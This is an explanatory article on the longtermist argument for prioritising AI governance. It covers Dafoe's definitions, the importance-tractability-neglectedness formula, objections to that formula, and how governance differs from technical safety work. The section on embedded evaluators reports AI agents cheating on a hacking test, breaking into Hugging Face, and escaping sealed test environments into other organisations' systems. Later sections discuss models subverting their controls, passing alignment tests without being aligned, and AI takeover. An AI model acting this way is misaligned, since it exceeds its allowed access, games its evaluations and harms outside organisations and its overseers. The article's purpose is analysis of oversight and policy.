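# The Longtermist Case for Prioritising AI Governance

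## What AI governance, longtermism and a cause area are

The longtermist case for prioritising AI governance is an argument about how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Its proponents hold that how humanity builds, controls and shares powerful artificial intelligence (AI) is among the most important issues of the coming decades, that the results could last as long as humanity does, and that too few people work on it. Its best-known statement is *AI Governance*, an essay published in September 2020 by Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at the University of Oxford. Dafoe called the field new and relatively neglected, and expected it to become one of the most important issue areas in the world. The argument developed among effective altruists, people who use evidence and reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good with what they have, and it uses their terms.

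### AI governance

Dafoe's lecture slides, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (2019), distinguish two senses of "governance". The descriptive sense covers the processes by which people make decisions and carry them out, including norms, policies, institutions and laws. The normative sense covers only good processes, which usually means effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive ones. Every AI company already has governance in the descriptive sense, even if it amounts to little more than the founders' habits and ordinary contract law, but some may have none in the normative sense. People who talk about working on or funding AI governance usually mean trying to turn existing arrangements into good ones.

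Dafoe's 2020 essay gives a normative definition of this kind, in which AI governance is about how humanity can "best navigate the transition" to a world with advanced AI. This includes how people make decisions about AI and which institutions and arrangements would help them decide well. In a footnote, Dafoe defines advanced AI as systems substantially more capable and more dangerous than those of 2020. The definition is deliberately loose and does not require artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do almost any mental work a person can do. But because its baseline is 2020, more systems qualify as AI improves. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, describe AI agents that operate a web browser or a computer for some tasks without human supervision. By the standard of 2020, those agents are already advanced AI and the transition is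 under way.

Berger and Oehlsen wrote for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The other widely used definition of AI governance comes from the same foundation. Muehlhauser's *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020) defines it as the "local and global norms, policies, laws, processes, politics, and institutions" that affect what the development and deployment of AI do to society, and notes that this means more than governments. The definition includes no goal or threshold of capability, so it covers both a rule about software that sorts job applications and a treaty on the most powerful models. The foundation funds only work that may improve the outcome of "transformative AI", which is software with at least as profound an effect on the world's course as the Industrial Revolution had. Muehlhauser did not require grantees to care about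 that outcome themselves. The money went both to research on what good governance would be and to efforts to get companies and governments to adopt it.

*Advanced AI Governance*, a later literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, more or less combines the two definitions, but adds that governance should help the world choose what role advanced AI will have, as well as navigate the transition. Dafoe's wording takes the arrival of advanced AI as given. The word "choose" leaves room for delaying it or rejecting parts of it, and the review includes proposals for a temporary or permanent pause in AI development.

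All of these definitions are much wider than regulation, if regulation means rules that a state imposes on companies and enforces. Dafoe's is wider because many kinds of people make decisions about AI. The essay mentions researchers, activists, chief executives, generals, diplomats and heads of state, and a regulator has little power over most of them. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda published two years before the essay, says that people who build and use advanced AI need the right goals, incentives and worldview to do it for the benefit of humanity, as well as time, training, resources, support and an organisational home. Making the systems themselves safe is the job of technical safety research, the neighbouring field. A company board that can stop a chief executive from rushing out a model supplies some of what these people need. So would a treaty that let two rival governments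 slow down without either fearing that the other would race ahead, or a professional norm under which engineers refuse to release a model that outsiders have not tested.

Open Philanthropy's definition explicitly covers the same ground, since it includes norms, processes and politics. Berger and Oehlsen give current examples. Several AI companies have adopted "if-then" policies, which commit them in advance to certain safeguards if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous capability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, develops safety standards. Researchers study what international institutions for AI might look like. The examples also include laws such as California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to adopt particular safety and security practices. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the research institute that Dafoe founded, divides the subject similarly.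 It says most of its research addresses four questions, one of which concerns regulation. The others are how developers can make responsible decisions, what international coordination can do, and how access to computing power shapes outcomes.

Muehlhauser's favourite precedent for AI governance is an American programme to dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons, which worked through government funding rather than regulation of companies. In 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up with more than 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory and over a million people working at its nuclear facilities. Two American foundations, Carnegie and MacArthur, paid for a task force whose report, by Ash Carter and others, reached the senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. They then introduced a law under which the United States spent hundreds of millions of dollars helping the successor states dismantle their arsenals.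 By 2013 the programme had dismantled 7,616 warheads. Muehlhauser offers this as proof that governing a technology can have a very large effect, but is careful not to suggest that AI resembles nuclear technology.

### Longtermism and existential risk

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord coined the term around 2017. Its defenders reason that future people matter as much as people alive now, that there may be vastly more of them, and that some actions today will affect how their lives go, or whether they live at all. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) note in *Essays on Longtermism* that the usual appeals to think ahead, about climate or poverty, concern decades or perhaps a century, whereas longtermists consider effects thousands or even millions of years away. Nuclear waste storage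 is one of the few matters governments already consider on a similar scale.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, define strong longtermism as the view that impact on the far future is the most important feature of what people do today. In MacAskill's terms, this makes the long-term future *the* key priority of our time, where longtermism makes it only *a* key priority. Their thesis covers only the most important decisions people now face, such as how a society spends unrestricted funds or which career a person chooses. In those decisions, they claim, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. "Good" here means good as far as anyone can judge when deciding, and the far future starts surprisingly late, say a hundred years after the decision. They compare humanity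 to an imprudent teenager, whose choice of what to study matters far more for the decades afterwards than for that year's enjoyment.

Greaves and MacAskill's worked example is the Spaceguard Survey, which NASA began in 1996 to look for asteroids on course for Earth. By 2012 it had cost $71 million and had tracked over 90% of the near-Earth asteroids a kilometre or more across. Greaves and MacAskill assume that the impact of a ten-kilometre asteroid would carry a 1% risk of human extinction, and that with warning people could cut that risk by a twentieth. They conclude that each $100 lowered the probability of extinction by at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. If one expects 10¹⁸ people still to be born, a figure they regard as low, that reduction amounts to 500 additional lives, whereas $100 spent on bednets against malaria saves 0.025. On their most restricted figure, 10¹⁴ future people, the survey yields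 0.05 lives per $100, which is still more than bednets save. Another $100 spent on searching would yield only 0.00003 lives on the restricted figure, because astronomers have already found most of the large asteroids. The result therefore depends on the moral view, on how large a future one expects and on how much of the cheap work has already been done.

The asteroid is an existential risk, the concept that most often links longtermism to AI. Dafoe takes the definition from Ord, as a risk of extinction or of some other destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's older wording, in *Existential Risk*, requires that destruction to be permanent and drastic. A war that killed a billion people would therefore not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt what they had lost. A world dictatorship could be one even if everybody lived, and Greaves and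 MacAskill describe how AI might bring that about. In their scenario, an authoritarian country is the first to build AI far beyond human ability and uses its lead to dominate the world. AI police and an AI army make revolt impossible, and before dying the ruler hands power to a machine that has the same goals and never ages.

An existential risk factor, also Ord's term, is something that raises existential risk indirectly. Dafoe compares it to smoking, which causes so much cancer that a policy against smoking can save more people than funding chemotherapy. War between great powers is the standard example. It need not end humanity by itself, but it makes a nuclear exchange or the release of an engineered pathogen more likely, and it gives both sides a reason to hurry their AI projects and skimp on testing. The concept matters a great deal for AI governance because most of what institutions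 can do is reduce risk factors. Few treaties or company charters would stop a dangerous machine at the last moment, but they might make it less likely that anyone builds one in a hurry.

### Cause areas

A cause area is a problem that someone considers alongside many others when deciding where to put their money or career. Such broad comparisons are unusual. A transport ministry weighs roads against railways, and a cancer charity weighs one line of cancer research against another, but neither asks whether its whole budget would do more good fighting malaria. Treating AI governance as a cause area means asking whether the next dollar or working year would do more good if spent on it than on global poverty, pandemics or the treatment of farm animals. The comparison needs common criteria, and there are usually three. Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025) says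 the funder looks for problems that are important, neglected and tractable.

The case for AI governance is therefore a claim about what additional effort would achieve. A smaller problem that nobody has worked on can be a better choice than an enormous one that already has thousands of able people working on it. Someone can also rank AI governance first without believing that everybody should work on it.

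Philanthropic funders think in this way most explicitly, because their job is to choose among problems. Open Philanthropy has made grants on AI safety since 2015, and EA Funds, a smaller grantmaker, has set up a Transformative AI Fund, mainly for technical safety and AI governance. Career advisers, of which 80,000 Hours is the best known in this field, do the same for the people they advise. Researchers also think this way. Dafoe's essay aims to explain AI governance "as a cause area", and the 2018 agenda applies the same three tests to the choice of research questions within the field.

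### How the argument and the field began

The field's first overview was Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), on AI vastly better than humans at every important task. Four years later, Dafoe still recommended it to newcomers in his research agenda, especially its chapters on how fast an "intelligence explosion" might go, whether one project could gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, and worlds with several powerful AIs. These questions concern power as much as engineering. Bostrom worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, Dafoe recalled that scholars there had long been thinking about such systems. By the time of the interview, almost a dozen people at the institute had formed a governance group.

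That group was the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which Dafoe founded in 2018 as the successor to a research group at Yale (2016) and a programme at Oxford (2017). At the end of its first year, it had five full-time researchers and a network of affiliates. Its research agenda, published in August 2018, divided the subject by analogy with building a city. Building one requires knowing the price and strength of steel (the technical landscape), understanding what developers, residents and businesses want and how they might harm one another (AI politics), and drawing the best plan (ideal governance). In the 2018 annual report, Dafoe called the governance of AI the most important global issue of the coming decades and "highly neglected". The 2020 essay made milder claims, that AI governance would be *among* the most important issue areas and was *relatively* neglected. It also gave more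 space than most longtermist writing on AI to conventional scenarios, in which no superintelligence suddenly appears.

GovAI left Oxford in 2021 because Dafoe had the chance to take a senior post at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and the university would not allow a dual appointment. It became an independent non-profit with Dafoe as one of its leaders. A reader of the announcement objected that an institute that studies how states should regulate AI companies would now be led by an employee of one. GovAI replied that staff with a clear conflict of interest would stand aside from the relevant decisions, and later said that it took no money from private companies.

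The argument also changed what other organisations did. 80,000 Hours had ranked risks from AI as its top problem since 2016 while continuing to advise on many others. In 2025 it decided to put its new effort into helping people work on the transition to a world with AGI. It thought that AGI was plausible by 2030 and that there was still time to influence what happened before laws and norms were in place. It would do little or no further research on careers in other cause areas, and conceded that those areas would become more neglected as a result. One reader replied that if transformative AI was five years away, the world needed its specialists in nuclear weapons and pandemics to be as effective as possible now, whether or not they believed the forecast. 80,000 Hours agreed that their work was important, and said it would choose what to cover by how much the work helped AI go better, even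 if the work did not seem to be about AI.

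## The argument for giving AI governance priority, premise by premise

Dafoe did not write the 2020 essay as a formal argument, but a reader can reconstruct one from it with six premises:

1. AI will be among the most impactful developments of the coming decades.
2. How well that goes depends on collective decisions, and not only on engineering.
3. Some of those decisions will have lasting effects.
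4. Lasting effects matter greatly.
5. Few people work on the decisions.
6. More work would improve them.

The conclusion is that more people and money should go into AI governance.

Dafoe states the first premise almost word for word, and the fifth by remarking that the field is new and relatively neglected. The others are less explicit. Dafoe supports the second with examples. Developers who believe they are in a winner-take-all race have a strong incentive to cut corners on safety, and some harms, like the urban sprawl that followed the combustion engine, are hard to blame on any one person or group. Dafoe presents the third through scenarios, such as one in which surveillance and the displacement of workers lead to a worldwide totalitarian regime and bad values become permanent. For the sixth, Dafoe describes how research could give future decision-makers better insights and more competent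 advisers, but does not estimate how much their decisions would improve. Dafoe was writing mainly for longtermists, who already accept the fourth premise, and so does not defend it.

Someone who rejects the second premise, and thinks good engineering will determine how AI turns out, should fund technical safety research instead. If the third premise is false, mistakes about AI could still do great harm, but later generations could correct them, and AI governance would look much like other technology policy. If either the fifth or the sixth is false, additional funding for AI governance might be a poor use of money even if AI is the most important issue in the world.

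Even if all six premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow, because similar premises might hold for another cause area, such as preventing engineered pandemics. Dafoe's essay does not compare the two as uses of money. The closest it comes is a footnote with Ord's estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe within a hundred years: 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. Those estimates don't show how much a donor could do about each danger.

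### What one more dollar achieves

Effective altruists often make the comparison with a formula. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, a wiki article, Holden Karnofsky developed an informal version around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became Open Philanthropy. Owen Cotton-Barratt turned it into an equation in late 2014. (ITN stands for importance, tractability and neglectedness, and importance here means scale.) The equation appears in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, and it splits the good done by one more dollar, or one more person, into three factors:

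good done / extra dollar = (good done / share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved / proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources / extra dollar)

The three factors are scale (good done per share of the problem solved), tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability (share of the problem solved per proportional increase in resources), and neglectedness (proportional increase in resources per extra dollar). Multiplying them cancels the shared terms and leaves good done per extra dollar, which is what the donor wanted to know. Neglectedness is one divided by the total already being spent, so an extra dollar adds a ten-millionth to a budget of $10 million, whatever the budget is for.

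The equation is true by definition because its terms cancel, so the only question is whether it is useful. 80,000 Hours recommends it for work such as political advocacy and original research, where nobody has the cost-effectiveness data that exist for some health programmes. It is very hard to estimate directly how much a dollar changes the chance of a good AI treaty, but somewhat easier to guess how much a treaty would matter, how much more progress doubling the effort would bring, and how much people spend on that effort now.

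Here is an invented example. Problem A is ten times as large as problem B, but gets a hundred times as much money.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of healthy life saved by solving all of it | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Years saved per 1% solved (scale) | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Share solved by 1% more resources (tractability) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Current spending | $1 billion | $10 million |
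| Increase from an extra $100,000 (neglectedness) | 0.01% | 1% |
| Years saved by the extra $100,000 | 10 | 100 |

B scores ten times higher, because its hundredfold advantage in neglectedness outweighs its tenfold disadvantage in scale. If B were also ten times less tractable, the two would tie. For real problems, all three inputs are guesses, so a tenfold lead would be only weak evidence for a ranking. 80,000 Hours has reasonable confidence in a ranking only when the scores differ by a factor of about a hundred, and treats differences below about thirty as close calls.

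Someone can therefore consider A the more important problem and still give the next $100,000 to B. Mass immunisation of children, for example, is extremely effective, but governments and large foundations already pursue it so vigorously that 80,000 Hours doubts it will be a top opportunity for future donors. AI governance could likewise remain one of the most important issues in the world long after it has stopped being the best use of additional money.

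### Logarithmic returns

How soon that happens depends on how quickly returns diminish. In a series of essays for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt proposed a "law of logarithmic returns", under which the benefits from a field grow with the logarithm of the resources invested. Each doubling then adds about the same benefit, so going from $10 million to $20 million does as much good as going from $20 million to $40 million, although the second step costs twice as much. The value of an extra dollar is therefore inversely proportional to the amount already spent, and a dollar does a tenth as much good in a field with ten times the money.

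In the formula, this means that tractability stays constant as a field grows, and the whole decline in returns comes from falling neglectedness. If problem B behaves like this, raising its budget from $10 million to $100 million would solve about 23% of it and save 23,000 years of healthy life. Spending the same $90 million on A would save about 8,600 years. But once B has $100 million, the next $100,000 would do as much good on A as on B, and beyond that A is the better choice.

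Cotton-Barratt derives the law by treating a field as a collection of separate problems, some thousands of times harder than others. Suppose about equal numbers of problems cost around $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million to solve, and the hard ones are no more valuable on average than the easy ones. People tend to finish the easy ones first, so each tenfold step up in difficulty yields roughly the same benefit as the last, at ten times the cost. This roughly holds even if nobody knows which problems are easy and everyone works on all of them at once. In a simple model with 200 problems, each 5% harder than the one before, doubling the resources from 1,000 units to 2,000 cut the value of further work by a factor of 1.9, compared with 2 under the law. With only 100 problems, most of which were solved by then, the factor was 1.4.

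Some evidence for the law comes from scientific research. The number of new drugs approved in the United States has risen roughly in a straight line while spending on drug research has grown exponentially, as one would expect if returns were logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt grants that there may be other causes. In 1978, Nicholas Rescher reached a similar conclusion about first-rate scientific discoveries. Cotton-Barratt suggests that the law could also apply to lobbying for a range of related policy changes, which is close to AI governance work, but gives no data on lobbying.

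The derivation also excludes fields in which one success is worth far more than the next. AI governance could well be one of these, if a single agreement between the United States and China mattered more than everything else in the field. Cotton-Barratt models such cases separately, as a single problem of unknown difficulty. In this model, the expected benefit of another dollar is kB/z, where B is the benefit of a solution, z is the money spent so far and k is tractability, so the expected benefit again falls as spending rises. A variant for problems with several funders uses annual spending instead of z. It sets k to the probability of success by some future level of total spending, divided by the natural logarithm of the ratio of that level to the total so far.

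Cotton-Barratt applies this method to nuclear fusion, using rough guesses of $5 billion in annual spending, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches a hundred times its current level. This gives about $22 of benefit per dollar. If success took a thousand times current spending, the figure would still be about $14, because the estimate depends only on the logarithm of that multiple. Cotton-Barratt infers that tractability may matter less than the other two factors unless a problem is close to impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine. If that is right, one can argue for AI governance mainly from its scale and neglect, and be fairly vague about how a good treaty would come about.

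### Objections to neglectedness as a guide

All this assumes diminishing returns, which very small fields may not have. *A cause can be too neglected*, a post by an animal advocate, gives the example of fish used as bait, a problem that seemingly nobody was working on. The first person to take it up has no earlier research to build on, no mentors and no organisation to join, and has to win support from people who have never heard of the issue. Donny Feng argues that passing legislation is similar because it takes a lot of resources before any benefit appears. A bill that falls one vote short achieves nothing, however much effort its supporters put into winning the other votes.

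In a note to *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, 80,000 Hours accepts that returns may increase while fewer than about a hundred people work on an issue, but treats diminishing returns as the norm for broad areas. There is little evidence on young fields. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler in which the number of first-rate contributors to new fields grew with the square root of all contributors. Those returns still diminish, but more slowly than the logarithmic law predicts. With four times as many people, the next person adds half as much, rather than a quarter. As a practical fix, readers of the post on bait fish suggested calculating neglectedness for the sum one can actually invest rather than for a single dollar. A large sum might get a field past its set-up costs, while a small one would be spent entirely on them.

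The objection was probably partly right about AI governance in GovAI's first year. But it is a reason to found institutions and bring people in together, not to leave a field alone. It also implies that the first wave of growth may have made the next researcher more useful.

Another worry is that a cause may be neglected for good reasons. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, a post on the EA Forum, considers a case in which all donors are well informed and share the same values. They would keep moving money towards whatever did the most good per dollar until every funded cause did equally well. Neglectedness would then not help anyone choose among funded causes, and a cause with no funding would be one that wasn't worth funding. Real donors don't meet these conditions, but they often know something about which causes are worth funding. Ageing causes almost two thirds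 of the world's ill health, according to 80,000 Hours, and very few institutes try to prevent its underlying causes, partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard.

The usual reply is that neglect is a good sign when people neglect a problem for bad reasons, especially when they do not value what the donor values. 80,000 Hours puts future generations in this category. The post recommends looking directly for such conflicts of values, because they predict neglect without suggesting that a problem is hopeless.

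For AI governance, this reply is only partly convincing. Few institutions may act for future people because they cannot vote or donate, but a catastrophe caused by AI would also harm people alive today, whose governments have strong reason to care about it. Something else must also explain the neglect, such as how new the problem is, or people's tendency to prepare for a disaster only after one has happened (80,000 Hours gives the example of buying earthquake insurance after an earthquake). Anyone who drops the fourth premise loses much of the best explanation for the fifth, and has more reason to worry that the field is neglected because it is difficult.

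The result also depends on how one defines the problem. "Combating malaria" does better than "global health" because malaria is an unusually promising part of global health, and 80,000 Hours warns that a motivated person could make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it. *ITN 201: pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (2025), a guide to errors in rough calculations with the formula, shows how this can happen by accident. Suppose a project will vaccinate 100 people, and someone redefines the problem to include another 100,000 in a war zone whom nobody can reach. The scale goes up about a thousandfold and spending hardly changes. Many people assume that tractability rarely differs between problems by more than a factor of a hundred, so they lower their estimate of it by at most that much. The project now looks at least ten times better, although the money would still vaccinate the same 100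 people.

The guide's other main example is a mismatch in which people use a broad definition of a problem to estimate its scale but a narrow one to count the effort already going into it. The case for AI governance is especially prone to this mistake. Dafoe defines the field broadly enough to include officials who, by Dafoe's account, already work on tax, competition and trade controls. Anyone who uses that definition to estimate scale should also count those officials and the policy staff of AI companies, not only the few people who call their work AI governance. For example, if problem B's $10 million were only the specialists' budget, and others were spending $90 million on equally useful work, B's tenfold lead over A would disappear.

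*ITN 201* recommends first deciding which work to count as effort, then defining the problem by that work. A donor considering research on AI treaties would then ask how much good that research could do at most, which is far less than the value of a good transition. 80,000 Hours usually leaves out indirect effort and lowers tractability to compensate, which should give about the same answer if done consistently. Neighbouring fields raise the same difficulty, because including the whole of Ord's 1 in 10 in the scale of both AI governance and technical safety research credits each field with removing a risk that may take both to remove.

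## How AI governance differs from technical safety research

Technical safety researchers ask whether people can make an AI system do what they intend, and how to tell whether it does. People who work on AI governance ask who should decide which systems to build, when, under what checks and for whom. Suppose a company is about to release a model that can run a bank's computer systems. Technical researchers would ask whether training has taught the model to hide its mistakes. Governance researchers would ask whether the company should be allowed to release it before an outsider has checked for this, who the outsider should be, and what to do if a rival skips the check.

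Technical safety research looks for ways to build safe AI systems, which engineers would still need even if every company and government had sincerely agreed to build only safe ones. AI governance deals with questions that would remain even if every AI system did exactly what its operator wanted, such as who the operators should be.

Engineers do a good deal of governance work, and much of that work happens inside AI companies, so neither a person's training nor their employer shows which field they are in.

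### Evaluators inside the companies

In 2026 OpenAI's internal AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a hacking test. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the open internet from supposedly sealed test environments and got into other organisations' systems. Both companies then promised to let outside experts work on their premises as "embedded evaluators", as Tom's Guide recounts in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

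Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, but has given the deepest access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most capable models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public as long as it does not reveal what was withheld. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish all the evidence behind them, because some of it would help malicious actors or is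 commercially sensitive. Its other evaluators have less access, and SecureBio, which is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval before it can publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them aligned and under control (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the other three organisations' tasks. METR is examining OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire is analysing models during training.

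OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors cannot read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees at all. Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

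Most of these evaluators' work is technical. A safety researcher at OpenAI might well ask Apollo's question, whether training gave a model an incentive to subvert its controls. The work counts as governance because the evaluators have the right to enter the company, see internal evidence, publish, and tell the public what they could not examine. Who uses the results also matters. Goodfire's findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve the models, so its project is close to ordinary technical safety research. METR's work at Anthropic is more clearly governance, because it helps outsiders decide how far to trust the company.

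The main weaknesses of these arrangements are also in governance, and a better test for deceptive models would not fix them. The arrangements are voluntary, and each company chooses its evaluators. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they evaluate.

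### Treaty hardware, company frameworks and technical AI governance

Hardware for verifying a treaty is harder to classify. Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit the computing power used to train any one model. Each would want proof that the other was complying, but neither would let foreign inspectors copy its models. Chips that kept a tamper-proof record of their own use might provide that proof. Designing them would be difficult engineering, but it would not make any AI system more reliable or better aligned. The work belongs to governance, even if only engineers do it, because its purpose is to let each government check the other's compliance.

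A company's "if-then" safety policy raises both technical and governance questions. Whether a model has crossed the capability threshold that triggers the safeguards is a technical question of measurement. What the company must then do, and who can contradict it if it denies that the model has crossed the threshold, are governance questions.

METR ran into both difficulties in a review that began before the embedded arrangement. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined how the August 2026 report dealt with AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Better measurements might settle whether they had, but would not have resolved the other difficulty. According to METR's *Independent Assessment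 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions because the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster. At present, Anthropic itself decides how to weigh that danger against the public's interest in checking.

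In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), Anka Reuel, Ben Bucknall and colleagues call the overlap between the fields technical AI governance, which they define as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. Such work can show where someone needs to intervene, help policymakers judge their options, or provide ways to enforce and comply with rules. Treaty chips are an example of the last, as are methods that let an auditor test a model without being able to steal it. Some research serves both fields equally well. For example, a tool that reveals a model's hidden reasoning would help its developer correct the model and help an inspector decide whether to believe the developer.

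### Substitutes and complements

Dafoe writes that work on safety and work on managing competition are sometimes substitutes, meaning that progress on one reduces the need for the other. Developers who are not racing have more time to test, so they may get by with cruder safety methods, and a race would be less dangerous if safe methods were cheap and reliable. The two are sometimes complements, meaning that progress on one makes the other more useful. Dafoe's examples are verification technology, which could make global coordination easier, and a better understanding of the risks of competition, which could help safety researchers decide what to work on.

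Suppose a good outcome requires that a safe method exists, which has a probability of 0.6, and that developers adopt it if it does, which has a probability of 0.5. The chance of a good outcome is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Raising the first probability by 0.1 gives 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and raising the second by 0.1 gives 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Raising either probability by 0.1 adds 0.1 times the other, so a donor who could fund either increase should choose the one that raises the lower probability, here adoption.

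Now suppose that either field could secure a good outcome alone. Technical research has a 0.6 chance of producing a safe method so easy to adopt that everyone uses it voluntarily. Governance has an independent 0.5 chance of producing an agreement that stops anyone from building dangerous systems. The outcome is bad only if both fail, so the chance of a good outcome is 1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.80.

| | Both are necessary | Either is enough |
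|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Technical probability up by 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Governance probability up by 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| Both up by 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.88 |

In the second case, improving the stronger factor is better. Working on both fields together gains 0.12 in the first case, slightly more than the sum of the separate gains, and 0.08 in the second, slightly less. So the fact that governance is further behind is a reason to fund it only to the extent that a good outcome needs both fields.

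Even then, the advantage of governance work in this example is small. If raising the chance of adoption by 0.1 cost more than 1.2 times as much as raising the chance of a method by the same amount, technical work would be the better use of money. The two probabilities also affect each other. If the research that raised the chance of a method to 0.7 also made the method cheaper, and so raised the chance of adoption to 0.55, the chance of a good outcome would be 0.385, which is higher than governance work achieves alone. Similarly, a slowdown might raise the chance of a method by giving researchers more time.

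### Why solving alignment would not be enough

In the narrow technical sense, an AI system is aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want, whether or not what they want is good. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) bases an argument about AGI on this point, defining AGI as AI that is better than humans at virtually all mental work.

The usual case for alignment is that power and resources are useful for almost any goal, so a capable enough system with the wrong goals would have reason to take control from humans. An aligned system would not do this on its own, but it would do what its operators wanted, even if they were thoughtless or malicious. Anyone with a monopoly on such a system might have more power than any technology gives people today, and could use that power to set up a dictatorship. Because such a plan requires a system that reliably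 follows its operators' instructions, success at alignment removes one obstacle to catastrophic misuse.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this a trade-off rather than an inescapable dilemma, because some approaches to alignment could in principle avoid raising the risk of misuse. But they argue that many current techniques, and foreseeable improvements to them, plausibly do raise it. They propose technical remedies, such as making systems more robust and developing ways to control systems that may not be aligned, but they particularly emphasise good governance.

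Alignment research may still do more good than harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that better alignment cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 10% but raised the risk of catastrophic misuse from 5% to 8%. The research would be well worth doing, though governance would have more misuse to prevent. The case for alignment research would be weaker if the risk of takeover were smaller than most alignment researchers think. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin has argued that extreme power would generally serve an AI's goals no better than moderate power, so a misaligned system might have no reason to seize control. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that for a system far superior to humans, taking over would have large benefits and few drawbacks. If Sharadin is right, alignment prevents less harm than its advocates suppose, but the danger from people who control a powerful system remains.

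Even well-meaning operators would have to decide who gives the system its orders. Dafoe calls this the problem of constitution design, meaning how the developer of a superintelligence should set up control over it and share what it produces. Engineers could build a system that obeys the chief executive, or one that refuses any order the board has not approved. Both systems would count as aligned, and choosing between them is a decision about who holds power.

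Technical safety research also doesn't settle how the proceeds of AI are shared. A system that did most office work exactly as instructed might make its owners extremely rich and leave millions of people without wages, even though it had no technical fault to correct. Aligned systems working for rival companies or states could also do harm by competing, even if each worked as its own side intended.

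### Why governance would not be enough either

A rule can only require what somebody knows how to do. If a law required developers to show, before release, that a model will not try to escape human control, no developer could currently do so convincingly. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra thinks auditors have a valuable role, but worries that plans for "verifying" and "auditing" have got ahead of the science. Even an auditor with full access and complete independence could only report that the company had run tests of unknown value.

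That could be worse than having no rule, if a certificate persuaded people to trust a system they would otherwise have watched closely.

Developers can slow down without waiting for a reliable test. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning in 2026 to improve safety. But someone must eventually decide that it is safe to speed up again, and that decision requires evidence. A treaty to stop development altogether would not require proof that any particular model was safe, but its members would need a way to detect cheating. Unless the halt were permanent, it would only give more time for technical work. In the first calculation above, perfect governance raises the chance of adoption to 1, but the chance of a good outcome rises no higher than 0.6.

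New technical methods can make rules easier to pass as well as to enforce. A company's claim that a requirement is impossible becomes much less plausible once a competitor has met it.

### Which is scarcer now

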